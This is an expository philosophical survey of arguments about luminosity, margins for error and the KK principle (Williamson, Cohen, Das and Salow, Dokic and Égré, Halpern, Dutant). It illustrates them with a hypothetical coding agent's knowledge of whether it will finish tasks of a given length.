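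A better judge, Henrietta, watches a glass drain. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before it is, then reaches 80%, the level she needs for belief, exactly when the glass becomes half empty. Her case is harder to dismiss, and Srinivasan accepts that if Henrietta knows at that moment that the glass is at least half empty, the condition is too strong. A case with two rows of apparent barns supports the condition better. Mirra believes with 70% confidence that the first row consists of barns, which it does. She is 69% confident that the second row does too, which falls just short of belief, but those barns are fake. It would be odd to say that she knows the first row is real when she came so close to believing that the second was.

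Even the stricter condition allows luminosity if confidence jumps at exactly the right point. Berker notes that physical systems rarely jump this precisely, and Srinivasan relies on an empirical premise about "creatures like us", who tend to have similar confidence in very similar situations. But a computer program can read a stored number and report whether it is at least 0.5, with no tendency to say yes at 0.4999. The argument therefore doesn't prove that machines have no luminous conditions. Whether it applies to a language model depends on whether the model's reports about itself come from such an exact reading or from a gradual process, like the person's judgements about feeling cold.

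In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz accepts the stricter condition for the sake of argument and still defends luminosity. He considers beliefs that contain the experience they are about, much as a quotation contains the quoted word. A person cannot think "I am now having this experience" in this way without having it. The belief is also about one particular moment, so it remains true when her confidence in it drops a millisecond later. She may therefore know that she is having this experience, but it is less clear that she knows it is an experience of cold. Similarly, a program that prints its current internal numbers reports them correctly, but the printout doesn't show whether they amount to uncertainty.

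### Whether the arguments reach belief

A system might not know what it knows and still be able to tell what it believes. De Rizzo asks whether Williamson's arguments also rule this out, and first tries replacing "knows" with "believes" throughout the argument about Magoo. The chain of reasoning then ends with Magoo believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall. This belief is false, but people can have false beliefs, so there is no contradiction.

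If the chain continued, Magoo's beliefs still could not all be true, because he would reject every height one by one while believing that the tree is between 60 and 6,000 inches tall. De Rizzo notes that limiting the principles to pertinent propositions can stop the chain before it gets that far.

The argument fails sooner if we assume only that anyone who believes something knows that they believe it. Magoo then knows that he believes the tree is not one inch tall. But his margin of error concerns what he knows about the tree, and he could believe this without knowing it. He therefore cannot take even the first step, which is to infer that the tree is not two inches tall.

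The cold morning example is a more serious threat, because it can be retold about a person who gradually stops believing that she feels cold. De Rizzo replies with theories on which people find out what they believe by thinking about the subject of the belief. To find out whether they believe it will rain, for example, they think about the weather. On such theories, confidence that one believes p could depend on confidence in p in two ways. It might jump from 0 to 1 when confidence in p becomes high enough for belief, so that there is no nearby case of slightly lower, misplaced confidence. Or it might always equal confidence in p, like a display that shows whatever a thermometer reads. The fact that the reading will change a moment later is no reason to doubt the display now.

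The comparison assumes that the display is exact. An inexact display would need its own margin of error. De Rizzo offers indirect support from experiments on how well people judge their own perceptual decisions, but concedes that this evidence is inconclusive. Engineers could make the link exact by having a program compute both its forecast and its statement of confidence from the same stored number. The program could then always know how confident it is that it will succeed at a task. But it might still not know whether its forecast was knowledge, because that also depends on how it would do on similar tasks.

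### Using a known margin only once

Michael Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, accepts that Magoo has a margin for error and can know it, but argues that he can use this knowledge only once. He compares Magoo with students whose two teachers cannot communicate with each other. Aya tells the students in writing that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob writes that there will be a quiz that week, and that if the students know from Aya's message that there is no quiz on some day, there will be none the next day either. The students can rule out Monday and then Tuesday, but not Wednesday, because what they know about Tuesday comes partly from Bob. The quiz takes place on Wednesday, and neither teacher has said anything false.

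In the same way, Magoo's margin describes what he can learn from one look at the tree. He knows by sight that the tree is not one inch tall. His knowledge that it is not two inches tall comes from sight combined with reasoning about his sight, so the margin does not apply to it, and the second round of the argument cannot begin.

A defender of Williamson can reply that all human knowledge is inexact, so inferred knowledge must have a margin too. Cohen answers that even if all knowledge has some margin, the margin need not always be the same. When knowledge combines sight, testimony and inference, the similarity of two cases no longer depends only on how close the heights are. He does not rule out an argument with a different margin at each round, but doubts that it would be as convincing.

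This reply fits the coding agent well, since its developers measured the margin for estimates based on task descriptions, not for everything the agent might work out. But even a single use of the margin can give the agent too much knowledge. In the fixed-margin model, the agent's impression of a 30-minute task rules out 24 minutes or less and 36 minutes or more. If the agent knows that its impression rules out 36, it can infer that the task is not within five minutes of 36, which rules out 31 to 35. The same reasoning at 24 rules out 25 to 29. The agent would then know that the task takes exactly 30 minutes, but learning how rough an estimate is does not normally make it exact.

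Cohen could answer that impressions usually give agents less knowledge than their margins allow. In his version of the story, Magoo looks at a clock and sees only that the minute hand is not at 00. Likewise, if the agent's impression ruled out only lengths above 50 minutes, using the margin once would only let the agent also rule out lengths from 46 to 50 minutes. The reply works for agents whose impressions give them much less knowledge than their margins allow, but it is harder to defend for the ideal agent of the fixed-margin model. It also doesn't answer the cold morning argument, because nobody in that argument uses knowledge of a margin.

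### Restricting closure

Another way to stop Magoo's reasoning is to deny closure, the principle that people know everything that follows from what they know. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, describe three kinds of exception. A person may lack a concept the conclusion requires. Their knowledge may not be available for reasoning, as when someone can dial a friend's number but cannot say its digits. Or thinking about the conclusion may undermine their belief in the premise. For example, someone who knows that they will teach logic next year may begin to doubt it when they ask whether they will die in a traffic accident first.

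None of these exceptions applies to Magoo. He has all the concepts, he is thinking about the tree's height, and asking whether it is two inches tall gives him no reason to doubt that it is taller than one. Each round requires only one very simple inference from two premises. Anyone who rejects the argument on these grounds must say that at some height Magoo knows both premises, correctly draws the conclusion and still does not know it.

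A better reason for restricting closure is that small risks add up over a long chain of inferences, as they do over 200 tasks that each have a 1% chance of failure. But this would justify doubting the chain's conclusion without identifying any bad step. It also assumes a weaker notion of knowledge than K, because K requires truth in every similar case.

Actual language models often fail to draw conclusions from information they have, so they may never reach the contradiction. But this doesn't reliably prevent the contradiction, since a user could lead a model through the inferences one at a time. Restricting closure also doesn't answer the cold morning argument, which doesn't rely on closure.

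### The case for keeping the KK principle

Rejecting the KK principle also creates a problem, because it sounds incoherent to say "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." Das and Salow, who credit Daniel Greco in particular with arguments of this kind, point out that this oddity is hard to explain if the principle is false. Some coherent people would then know that it is raining without being in a position to know that they know, and they should be entitled to say that sentence. Cohen lists Kevin Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* (2019) among recent defences of the principle.

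Das and Salow do not consider this argument conclusive, since other philosophers have tried to explain the oddity without the principle. For instance, if people should assert only what they know, then someone who says that it is raining but won't say whether they know it is refusing to stand by their own assertion. The coding agent would sound just as odd if it said that it would complete a 52-minute task but took no stance on whether it knew this, even though that would accurately describe its position in the fixed-margin model.

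Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend the KK principle by changing the account of reliability. In Das and Salow's summary, they define reliability in terms of normal conditions, so that anyone who is reliable is also reliably reliable. Stalnaker therefore rejects margin-for-error principles altogether.

Das and Salow keep safety and look at how people find out what they know. A person wondering whether to take an address book on holiday can recall where each of her friends lives and conclude that she knows all the addresses. She answers a question about herself by thinking about her friends. Das and Salow adopt a rule from Alex Byrne for such reasoning: if p, believe that you know that p. A person follows the rule only if she knows p, so the resulting belief is always true. If she merely believes p, she is only trying to follow the rule and may go wrong.

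That possibility seems to make the second-order belief unsafe. Suppose Magoo could easily make the same judgement about any tree up to five inches shorter than the one he sees. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall. But he might easily have formed the same belief about a 98-inch tree, and it would then have been true but too risky to be knowledge. In that case, the rule would have led him to believe falsely that he knew.

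Das and Salow reply that safety rules out only false beliefs with the same basis as the actual one. In their example, a woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had nearly escaped, and if it had, someone would have kept her from looking and falsely told her that it was there. She would then have drawn the same inference from a false belief. Her actual conclusion is still knowledge, so its basis must be an inference from something she knows, not from something she merely believes. If inferences with Byrne's rule work the same way, Magoo's second-order belief is also based on an inference from something he knows. No false belief can have that basis, so his belief is safe.

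One could instead say that the basis is an inference from a perceptual belief. This also gives the right result about the sheep, because in the other case the woman would have relied on testimony. But it counts the 98-inch tree as a relevant case, and the KK principle then fails. Das and Salow reject this option for including an irrelevant detail, because the woman's conclusion would have been just as true if she had learned about the sheep in some other way. That is a weak reason for treating Magoo's reasoning about the two trees as different, since he would notice no difference himself. Das and Salow also acknowledge that they have shown only that the second-order belief is safe, which may not be enough for knowledge.

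Even if Das and Salow's defence succeeds, it does little to help the user of a coding agent. Suppose the agent uses Byrne's rule and adds "and I know this" to every forecast of success. Whenever the forecast is knowledge, the addition is true and safe. But the agent adds the same words when the forecast is wrong or only luckily right, so the user cannot use them to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Das and Salow accept that people, too, may have no reliable way of finding out whether they know something, even if they always know that they know it when they do.

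## Separate operators for perceptual and reflective knowledge

Mr Magoo can see a tree, but he has to work out how good his eyesight is or learn it from someone else. In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (2007), Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré argue that Williamson ignores this difference in his case against the KK principle. He uses a single operator, K, both for what Magoo knows by sight and for what he knows about his sight, although a margin for error may apply to only one of them. They claim that using two operators removes the contradiction, so Magoo can have a margin for error and still know that he knows what he sees.

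Égré gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. This person presumably also knows that they know it, but not by looking. In another of his examples, a man can see that a chair is less than two metres tall, but his eyesight isn't good enough to tell whether a shelf is above or below two metres from the floor. He also knows that he believes that he knows the chair is under two metres, and he could add further levels without any of them seeming less certain. This example supports less than Égré needs, because it mostly concerns the man's knowledge of his own beliefs. A person could always know what they believe and still not know which of their beliefs are knowledge.

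### Magoo's argument with two operators

Kπp means that Magoo knows p perceptually, which here means by sight, and Kp means that he knows p reflectively. Reflective knowledge includes knowledge about his own knowledge and anything he can infer from it. The premises of Williamson's argument then change as follows, where pᵢ again means that the tree is i inches tall:

| Premise | With one operator | With two operators |
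|---|---|---|
| What Magoo sees | K¬p₁ | Kπ¬p₁ |
| His knowledge of his margin | K(K¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁) | K(Kπ¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁) |
| Introspection | Kp → KKp | Kπp → KKπp |
| Closure | K is closed under logical consequence | K is closed under logical consequence |

The new introspection premise is the bridge principle KK′: if Magoo knows something by sight, he knows reflectively that he does. The reasoning now goes as follows:

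1. Kπ¬p₁. Magoo sees that the tree is not one inch tall.
2. KKπ¬p₁. By KK′, he reflectively knows that he sees this.
3. K(Kπ¬p₁ → ¬p₂). This is one instance of the margin that he knows.
4. K¬p₂. By closure, lines 2 and 3 give him the reflective knowledge that the tree is not two inches tall.

In Williamson's version, the last line had the same form as the first, so Magoo could repeat the steps. Here the first line contains Kπ, but the last contains K. To repeat the steps, Magoo would need Kπ¬p₂, which does not follow from line 4.

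Magoo can see that a 666-inch tree is not two inches tall, so he can start again from there. But he can infer only one step beyond what he sees. If his margin is one inch, he sees that the tree is not 664 inches tall and infers that it is not 665. Because he has inferred this rather than seen it, he cannot go on to rule out 666 inches, the actual height.

Égré compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines knows that they are equal but still cannot see that they are. Similarly, Magoo can know that the tree is not 665 inches tall without being able to see that it isn't. Égré admits that the illusion isn't direct evidence for his account, but it does show that people can know something about an object in front of them without being able to see that it is true.

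Dokic and Égré also use the distinction against a second argument of Williamson's with a similar structure.

### A logic for the two operators

Égré turns this diagnosis into a formal system with five conditions:

- K obeys S4, a standard logic in which K is factive, closed under logical consequence and positively introspective.
- Kπ is factive (Kπp → p).
- KK′ links the two operators (Kπp → KKπp).
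- Magoo reflectively knows everything that is provable in the system. No such rule holds for Kπ.
- Kπ applies only to sentences that do not themselves mention knowledge, such as "the tree is not one inch tall".

The system implies that anyone who knows something perceptually also knows it reflectively. Since Kπp → p is one of its principles, Magoo reflectively knows that if he sees that p, then p is true. If he does see that p, then by KK′ he reflectively knows that he sees it. By closure, he reflectively knows p, so Kπp → Kp follows without using the margin.

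The converse, that Magoo knows by sight whatever he knows by reflection, does not hold. Suppose a model has just two situations, p is true in only one of them, and Magoo can tell them apart by reflection but not by sight. Where p is true, he knows it by reflection but not by sight. If the converse did hold, the two operators would be equivalent, and Williamson's argument would work again.

For the coding agent, Kπ can stand for what it knows from its rough impression of a task's length. In the fixed-margin model, an agent with a 52-minute task knew that it would succeed but did not know that it knew. In Égré's system, if the agent knows from its impression that it will succeed, it also reflectively knows that it has this knowledge, reflectively knows that it knows that, and so on without limit. The agent therefore has as many levels of reflective knowledge about a 52-minute task as about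 a 30-minute one.

The system therefore restores positive introspection for reflective knowledge, and it lets reflective knowledge cover whatever the agent knows perceptually. It does not restore positive introspection within perception, because Kπ cannot apply to a sentence that contains Kπ, so Kπp → KπKπp is not a formula of the system. The system also has no principle of negative introspection. At 58 minutes, the agent's impression doesn't establish that it will succeed, but nothing in the system implies that the agent knows this.

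Dutant objects in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* that the account has to treat "know" as ambiguous. This seems too harsh. Kπp implies Kp, so knowing by sight is one way of knowing, much as arriving by train is one way of arriving. A principle that applies only to knowing by sight doesn't make "know" ambiguous, just as train timetables don't make "arrive" ambiguous.

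Égré acknowledges that margins for error are not part of the system, so he has to add them as extra premises. He also acknowledges that he gives no account of when Kπp is true. Partly for this reason, he sketches some alternatives with only one knowledge operator.

### Seeing the limits of one's sight

Égré discusses an objection from Josh Snyder. A patient looking at an eye chart discovers that they cannot read letters below a certain size, and so seems to have perceptual knowledge of the limits of their own perception. Suppose the patient sees that a letter is either a D or an O but cannot tell which. They seem to see that even if it is a D, it might, for all they can see, be an O. In symbols, this is Kπ(D → ¬Kπ¬O), which places one Kπ inside another, and Égré's system forbids that.

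Égré replies that the patient's visual experience supports this judgement, but the judgement is not about that experience. The patient sees the letter and judges from how it looks that they cannot tell by sight which letter it is. Égré counts this judgement as reflective knowledge.

Even if Snyder is right, the eye chart alone would not save Williamson's argument. If Magoo could see the limits of his sight, he would know his margin perceptually. Deriving a contradiction for Kπ would also require that he see that he sees that the tree is not one inch tall, and that his visual knowledge be closed under logic. The eye chart supports neither claim. But it does make the line between perception and reflection less clear than Égré's system suggests, since the patient seems to notice the blur and their own inability at the same moment.

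Dokic later proposed a mechanism that could explain this. Some mental processes monitor others without representing what those processes are about. They respond to features such as fluency (how easily the processing goes) and produce feelings of certainty or uncertainty. A game show contestant who loses twice as much for a wrong answer as they win for a right one can wait until they feel certain before pressing the button, without having to think about their own knowledge. The patient's difficulty with the small letters could likewise produce a feeling of uncertainty, which the patient then uses as a premise when judging what they can read.

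If reflection learns about the limits of perception in this way, however, it can be wrong about them. Dokic distinguishes what a monitoring process responds to from what it normally correlates with. The feeling of knowing someone's name responds to how well the attempt to remember it is going, not to whether the name is stored in memory. The feeling is mostly right in everyday conditions, but psychologists can easily produce false feelings of knowing. A person may also know something without having the feeling. KK′ allows no exceptions, so feelings of certainty can support it only as an idealisation.

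### Whether reflection needs its own margin

KK′ requires reflection to be exact about what one knows perceptually. In the fixed-margin model, the agent's impression gives it perceptual knowledge that it will succeed at tasks of up to 55 minutes. By KK′, the agent reflectively knows that it has this perceptual knowledge even at 55 minutes, although it would lack it at 56. Suppose that reflection needed a margin too, so that the agent could know that it has perceptual knowledge only if it would still have it at slightly different lengths. Then, by KK′, whenever the agent had the perceptual knowledge at one length, it would also have it at the next. The knowledge would extend past 55 minutes to tasks at which the agent fails. This is the cold morning argument with "knowing perceptually" in place of "feeling cold".

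Égré therefore has to deny that reflection needs such a margin, and he gives two reasons. First, people can find out what they see by what the philosopher Robert Gordon calls an ascent routine. Someone who sees that it is raining can go straight from "it is raining" to "I see that it is raining", without inspecting their own mind and perhaps misjudging it. Second, Égré thinks that once a person is aware of feeling cold, the same awareness supports every further level of knowledge. He accepts that the first level, knowing that they feel cold, may need a margin, because they must feel cold with a certain intensity before they know it.

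An ascent routine works well for reporting one's judgements, but knowledge requires more than judgement. Suppose the tree is 665 inches tall and Magoo judges, correctly but by luck, that it is not 664. The routine leads him to conclude "I see that it is not 664 inches tall". If seeing here means knowing by sight, this is false, because he cannot tell 664 from 665. The rule that Das and Salow use to defend the KK principle has the same weakness.

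Égré's other reason comes from Hannes Leitgeb's review of Williamson's book. Leitgeb points out that feelings and beliefs have their own scales of similarity, and that the two could be "tuned to each other". A person would then start to know that they feel cold exactly when they start to feel cold. Whether human minds are like this is an empirical question. Égré thinks such tuning is more likely between knowing and knowing that one knows than between feeling and knowing, because the first two involve the same kind of similarity.

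This is plausible for the part of knowledge that lies within the system, such as an estimate that a program stores as a number and can read back exactly. But the stored number does not show how accurate the estimate would be for similar tasks, so reflection would need that information from elsewhere.

Dutant allows for imperfect reflection, in which a person's estimate of their own estimate can have its own margin of error. The idea also covers one artificial system's information about the state of another. Suppose Magoo's impression is that the tree is 100 inches tall, but he can be wrong by an inch about what his impression is. He may then know that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it, because with a slightly different impression he would not have known it. On this view, positive introspection holds only where the second estimate is exact. Dutant objects that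 Égré's system leaves no room for people who have only partial information about their own states.

Égré also considers the objection that his reply isn't general enough, since it answers the argument about Magoo but not the one about the cold morning. He largely accepts this, and agrees that feeling cold may well not be luminous, because a person can feel cold without knowing it. He rejects only Williamson's wider conclusion that no interesting mental condition is luminous. Knowing that one feels cold could be luminous even if feeling cold is not, and Égré says Williamson has not proved that knowledge of one's own knowledge needs a margin. But Égré's defence of the KK principle requires that such knowledge need no margin, which he hasn't proved either.

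### The original argument applied to reflective knowledge

Magoo's reflective knowledge covers the outside world as well as himself. He ends up reflectively knowing that the tree is not 665 inches tall, and this knowledge depends partly on his imperfect eyes. If it also needs a margin of an inch, and Magoo knows that it does, then K(K¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁) is true of reflective knowledge. That is Williamson's original premise, and in Égré's system K also satisfies the KK principle and closure. Starting from K¬p₁, Magoo can therefore rule out every height up to 666 inches, as before. Distinguishing two operators does not block this version of the argument, because it uses only K.

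Cohen considers a similar objection in an earlier paper, *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* (2021), and answers it with an example. Ann looks at an unmarked clock and sees that the minute hand is not pointing to zero. An oracle then tells her that it is not pointing to any minute from 1 to 16 or 18 to 59. She concludes that it is pointing to 17. Her knowledge is exact even though it rests partly on an inexact observation, so knowledge with a partly inexact source does not always have a margin itself.

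The example refutes the general claim, but nearly all of Ann's precision comes from the oracle, whereas Magoo has only his eyes and what he knows about them. We can test whether his conclusion needs a margin for error by asking whether it could easily have been false.

If the tree had been 665 inches tall, Magoo would not have known by sight that it was not 664. If his reflection is exact, he would have noticed that he lacked this knowledge and would not have inferred that the tree was not 665 inches tall, so his actual conclusion is safe. But if his reflection is slightly inexact, he might have taken himself to see that the tree was not 664 inches tall and wrongly inferred that it was not 665, so his actual conclusion is unsafe and does not count as knowledge.

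The size of the margin that Magoo's reflective knowledge of the tree needs thus depends on how accurately he can tell what he knows by sight. Égré can resist the rerun of the argument if reflection is exact, but he cannot use the rerun's failure as further support for the assumption that it is exact. Someone who thinks reflection is inexact will also reject KK′, so the two-operator derivation will stop at its second line.

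### From a rough impression to an exact length

Another problem arises even if reflection is exact. Égré describes the models in which his principles hold by using two accessibility relations. He writes xRy when someone in situation x cannot rule out y by reflection, and xRπy when they cannot rule it out perceptually. R must be reflexive and transitive, and Rπ must be reflexive. KK′ adds the following condition:

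If xRy and yRπz, then xRπz.

In other words, if reflection in situation x leaves open a situation y, then perception in x must leave open everything that it would leave open in y. Otherwise the agent could perceptually know something in x that it does not perceptually know in y, and in x it could not reflectively know that it has this knowledge.

No published work seems to combine this condition with a fixed margin. Suppose the coding agent has a 52-minute task and a margin of five minutes, so its impression leaves open every length from 47 to 57 minutes. If reflection left open 53 minutes, the condition would require the agent's impression to leave open 58 minutes as well, because its impression of a 53-minute task would. But 58 is six minutes from 52, which is outside the margin, so reflection rules out 53. It also rules out 51, because the agent's impression of a 51-minute task would leave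 open 46. The same reasoning excludes every other length, so the agent reflectively knows that the task takes exactly 52 minutes, even though its impression has a five-minute margin.

This holds for all lengths away from the ends of the scale. The agent's impression always leaves open a range 11 minutes wide, so the range for one length never fits inside the range for another. R therefore connects each situation only to itself, and the agent reflectively knows whatever is true about the length. If the task takes 58 minutes, for instance, the agent can't tell from its impression alone that it will succeed, because the impression leaves open 63 minutes. But by reflecting on this impression, the agent could work out that the task takes 58 minutes and that it will succeed.

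The result is weaker near the bottom of the scale. If the shortest task takes one minute, the impression of a six-minute task leaves open lengths from one to 11 minutes, and the impression of a one-minute task leaves open lengths from one to six. The second range lies inside the first, so at six minutes reflection may leave open some shorter lengths, though it still rules out every longer one. From seven minutes on, reflective knowledge is exact.

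A single use of a known margin was enough to make the ideal agent's estimate exact. The condition on R and Rπ shows that KK′ itself requires this exactness, however the agent reasons. Égré states the condition for an extended system, in which Kπ can apply to any sentence, but the result also holds in the original system. It needs only perceptual knowledge about the length of the task, such as that it takes between 47 and 57 minutes, and the original system allows such sentences.

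Dutant explains why such results arise. Suppose Magoo has a margin of one inch and knows that the tree is between 99 and 101 inches tall. Given the margin, he could not know this if the tree were 99 or 101 inches tall, so it must be 100. The fact that Magoo knows the tree is in this range therefore reveals more about its height than the range alone does. In Williamson's model, Magoo has no access to this extra information, which is why the KK principle fails. KK′ gives him access to it.

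#### Margins that vary

The margin is the same in every situation, so the agent knows exactly how rough its impression is, which makes its reflective knowledge exact. Suppose instead that the margin is anywhere from one to five whole minutes, depending on how clearly the user has described the task. If the task takes 52 minutes and the margin is five, the impression again leaves open any length from 47 to 57 minutes. But on reflection, the agent may now be unable to rule out a 54-minute task with a margin of three. Its impression of that task would leave open 51 to 57 minutes, and all of these lengths are open in the actual case too.

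Reflection may leave open any combination of length and margin whose range lies within the actual range of 47 to 57 minutes. The agent knows that its margin is at least one minute, and a one-minute margin allows lengths from 48 to 56 minutes. Reflection therefore narrows the range by only one minute at each end.

*Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* gives an example with the same structure. Ann sees that the minute hand is between 16 and 18, and her actual margin is one minute. An optometrist tells her only that her margin is at least 0.1 minutes. She can then narrow the range to between 16.1 and 17.9, but no further.

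The model still has some strange results. If the agent's margin for a task is one minute, the smallest possible, it can still learn the task's exact length by reflection. Allowing arbitrarily small margins would avoid this, but then the agent would not know of any minimum margin that it could use to rule out anything more. KK′ also implies that the agent can always rule out margins larger than its actual one. If a task takes 52 minutes and the agent's margin is five, it reflectively knows that its margin is not six, because with a margin of six it would not know perceptually that the task takes between 47 and 57 minutes. The model therefore does not fit an agent that wrongly suspects its estimates are worse than they are.

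#### Margins that are only necessary for knowledge

The fixed-margin model implies that the agent knows everything its margin allows, but the margin-for-error principle does not. Suppose the agent's impression of any task of up to 55 minutes establishes only that the task takes at most 60 minutes, and its impression of any longer task establishes nothing. This respects the five-minute margin, since every length within five minutes of 55 is at most 60.

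If the task takes 52 minutes, the agent then perceptually knows that it takes at most 60, and so that it will succeed. By KK′, the agent reflectively knows that it has this perceptual knowledge. Since it would lack that knowledge if the task took more than 55 minutes, it can lower its upper bound from 60 minutes to 55. But it still cannot tell whether the task takes 52 minutes or 20, because its impression would establish the same thing in both cases.

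Even in this case, the most favourable for Égré, the agent's reflective knowledge can have no margin. If the task takes 55 minutes, the agent reflectively knows that the task takes at most 55 minutes, which would be false if the task took one minute more. As with Magoo's tree, this knowledge is safe only if the agent can detect by reflection exactly where its perceptual knowledge stops. Weaker assumptions about the margin can thus prevent reflection from making every rough impression exact, but reflection itself must still be exact.

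### One operator for each source of knowledge

An agent usually has more than one source of information. A coding agent might estimate a task's length from the description, remember a similar task, and run tests on its program. Égré's approach extends to this case if each source has its own operator and its own bridge to reflective knowledge. With Kd for the description, Km for memory and Kt for tools, the bridges are:

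- Kdp → KKdp
- Kmp → KKmp
- Ktp → KKtp

If each source is factive, the earlier derivation shows that the agent reflectively knows whatever it knows from any of them. By closure, it can also combine what it knows from different sources. For example, if the description leaves open 47 to 57 minutes and the agent remembers that tasks of this type never take more than 54, it can reflectively know that the task will take 47 to 54 minutes.

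Separate operators also keep the agent from applying a margin to the wrong kind of knowledge. The margin its developers measured applies only to Kd, not to the upper limit of 54 minutes, which comes from memory, or to what the agent learns from running tests.

Cohen has three objections to using several operators. The first is that the distinction between perception and reflection does not generalise. Students who hear from two uncoordinated teachers face the same puzzle as Magoo, but both of their sources are testimony, and Cohen sees no principled reason to give two kinds of testimony different operators. But there is a reason to do so, because Bob's message is about what the students know from Aya's message, not what they know in general. An operator for knowledge from Aya represents this. So the operators should mark sources, whether or not one of the sources is perception.

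Cohen also points out that the number of possible introspection principles grows quickly. With n operators, there are n³ principles of the form "if one knows p in this way, then one knows in that way that one knows p in a third way". Two operators give eight principles, and the four for description, memory, tools and reflection give 64. Someone who accepts only a few may be choosing them just to avoid a contradiction. The three bridges and the KK principle for K are easier to justify as a group, because reflection receives information from every source, while a test tool has no information about what the agent remembers. Each bridge still needs its own defence. A single source with a fixed margin and an exact bridge makes the agent's reflective knowledge of the length exact, however rough its other sources are.

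Cohen's most important objection is that formulas such as KKp leave out how someone came to know p. A man may know that Paris is the capital of France, and know that he knows it, but have forgotten where he learned it. A coding agent could be in the same position if it shortens its notes by keeping "the program works" and deleting how it found this out. It may still know that the program works, and may even know that it knows. But it can no longer tell whether this came from a test or from its first impression of the task, so it does not know which margin for error applies.

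## Other formal models that keep positive introspection

Dokic and Égré answer Williamson by giving perception and reflection separate operators. Other logicians keep a single operator K and change a different part of the fixed-margin model. Some add the agent's own estimate to each situation, some evaluate nested statements about knowledge differently, and some apply the margin-for-error principle only to facts about the outside world. The last change does not help. The other two differ in whether the agent can still know how rough its estimates are.

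### A sensor with an unreliable reading

In the fixed-margin model, a situation consists only of a task length, so the agent knows the same things about any two tasks of equal length. Joseph Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* drops this assumption. He imagines a robot that measures the sweetness of coffee. Its sensor should give a reading of 0 for up to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, but it can be off by a few grains. A cup with 8 grains may give a reading of 1, and several sweet cups in a row may dull the sensor. Since one cup can produce two neighbouring readings, the robot reports that two cups are equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one.

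These reports are intransitive, because under this rule the robot always reports that cups one grain apart match and never reports that cups 30 grains apart do. But sameness of readings is transitive, since two tastings that each produce the same reading as a third also produce the same reading as each other. Halpern concludes that intransitive reports don't show that perception is intransitive.

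A situation in his model has two parts, an outside state and the robot's inner state. The robot knows p if p is true in every situation with the same inner state. For the coding agent, the outside state is the task's length and the inner state is an estimate that is never more than five minutes off. If the estimate is 52 minutes, the length must be between 47 and 57, so the agent knows that it will succeed. Its estimate is 52 in every situation it cannot rule out, so it knows this in all of them and therefore knows that it knows. The same reasoning applies at every further level. If the estimate is 58, the agent cannot rule out 63 minutes, so it doesn't know that it will succeed, but it does know that it doesn't know this.

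The model gives up the margin-for-error principle. Suppose the estimate is 52 minutes but the task takes 57. The agent knows that the task does not take 58 minutes, although that is only one minute more than the actual length. Magoo's chain of reasoning therefore cannot start, because it requires the agent to know that if it knows the length is not 58, the length is not 57 either. The agent cannot know this, because it is false in a situation that the agent cannot rule out.

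The next table compares what the two models imply about the agent's knowledge that it will succeed.

| Task length | Estimate | Lengths left open by the estimate | Fixed-margin model | Sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 47 to 57 | Knows, but does not know that it knows | Knows, at every level |
| 52 | 57 | 52 to 62 | Knows, but does not know that it knows | Does not know |
| 58 | 53 | 48 to 58 | Does not know | Knows, at every level |
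| 58 | 58 | 53 to 63 | Does not know | Does not know |

The sensor model is therefore stricter when an unlucky estimate leaves the agent without knowledge about a fairly easy task, and more generous when a lucky estimate gives it knowledge about a task close to its limit.

Halpern's own operator means "the robot reports that p", and it ignores situations that the robot considers implausible, so reports can be false. Suppose the robot assumes that its estimates are never more than two minutes off, but they can be five minutes off. If it estimates 57 minutes for a task that takes 62, it considers only lengths from 55 to 59 minutes and wrongly reports that it will succeed. It still has perfect introspection about its reports. It even reports that whatever it reports is true, because this holds in every situation that it considers plausible. This kind of introspection is therefore compatible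 with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured.

### Estimates in place of margins

Dutant defends the sensor model by pointing out that Williamson's description of Magoo supports two different principles:

- Magoo cannot rule out the height one inch below the tree's actual height.
- Magoo cannot rule out the height one inch below his estimate of the tree's height.

Williamson's argument needs the principle about the tree's actual height. But the principle about the estimate already makes Magoo's knowledge inexact, because he can never rule out the heights next to his estimate. Dutant thinks the principle about actual height looks unavoidable only because Williamson's model has a single situation for each height. In such a model, Magoo either always knows that a 100-inch tree is not 99 inches tall or never does. Williamson chooses "never" because "always" would make Magoo's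 knowledge exact. If the same tree can produce different estimates, Magoo can sometimes know that it is not 99 inches tall and sometimes not.

A model can drop the margin and still keep safety. Suppose a task takes 57 minutes and the agent's estimate is 52. The agent's belief that the task does not take 58 minutes could not easily have been false, because a 58-minute task would have produced an estimate of at least 53, and the agent would then not have held the belief. Dutant proposes more generally that someone knows p if and only if they could not have had their actual estimate if p had been false.

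Taken literally, this condition is very demanding. Dutant considers a mad scientist who makes Magoo estimate a tree's height when there is no tree, and replies that we can leave out such remote possibilities. The coding agent faces less remote ones, such as a user describing a two-hour task so badly that it looks like a 50-minute one. If we count such cases, an estimate of 50 minutes doesn't establish that the agent will succeed. If we leave them out, the five-minute limit on errors depends partly on which mistakes we choose to ignore.

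Dutant also objects to the fixed-margin model's explanation of why the KK principle fails. Suppose the agent has a 52-minute task and estimates 52 minutes. In the model, the agent does not know that it knows it will succeed, because the task might take 57 minutes, and then it would not know that it will succeed. But it would lack that knowledge only if its estimate were higher too, and an agent that can see its estimate is 52 can rule that out. In the fixed-margin model, the agent has to work out its own state from the state of the world, even if it has more direct information.

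This objection assumes that the agent can read its own estimate correctly, but Dutant's own version allows for imperfect reflection. Suppose the agent can misjudge its estimate by a minute. If its estimate is 55 minutes and it judges this correctly, it knows that it will succeed but doesn't know that it knows, because the estimate might be 56. If its estimate is 52, it also knows that it knows. Dutant also allows that, from some level upwards, a single state might serve as the estimate for every further level, so that no more knowledge would be lost.

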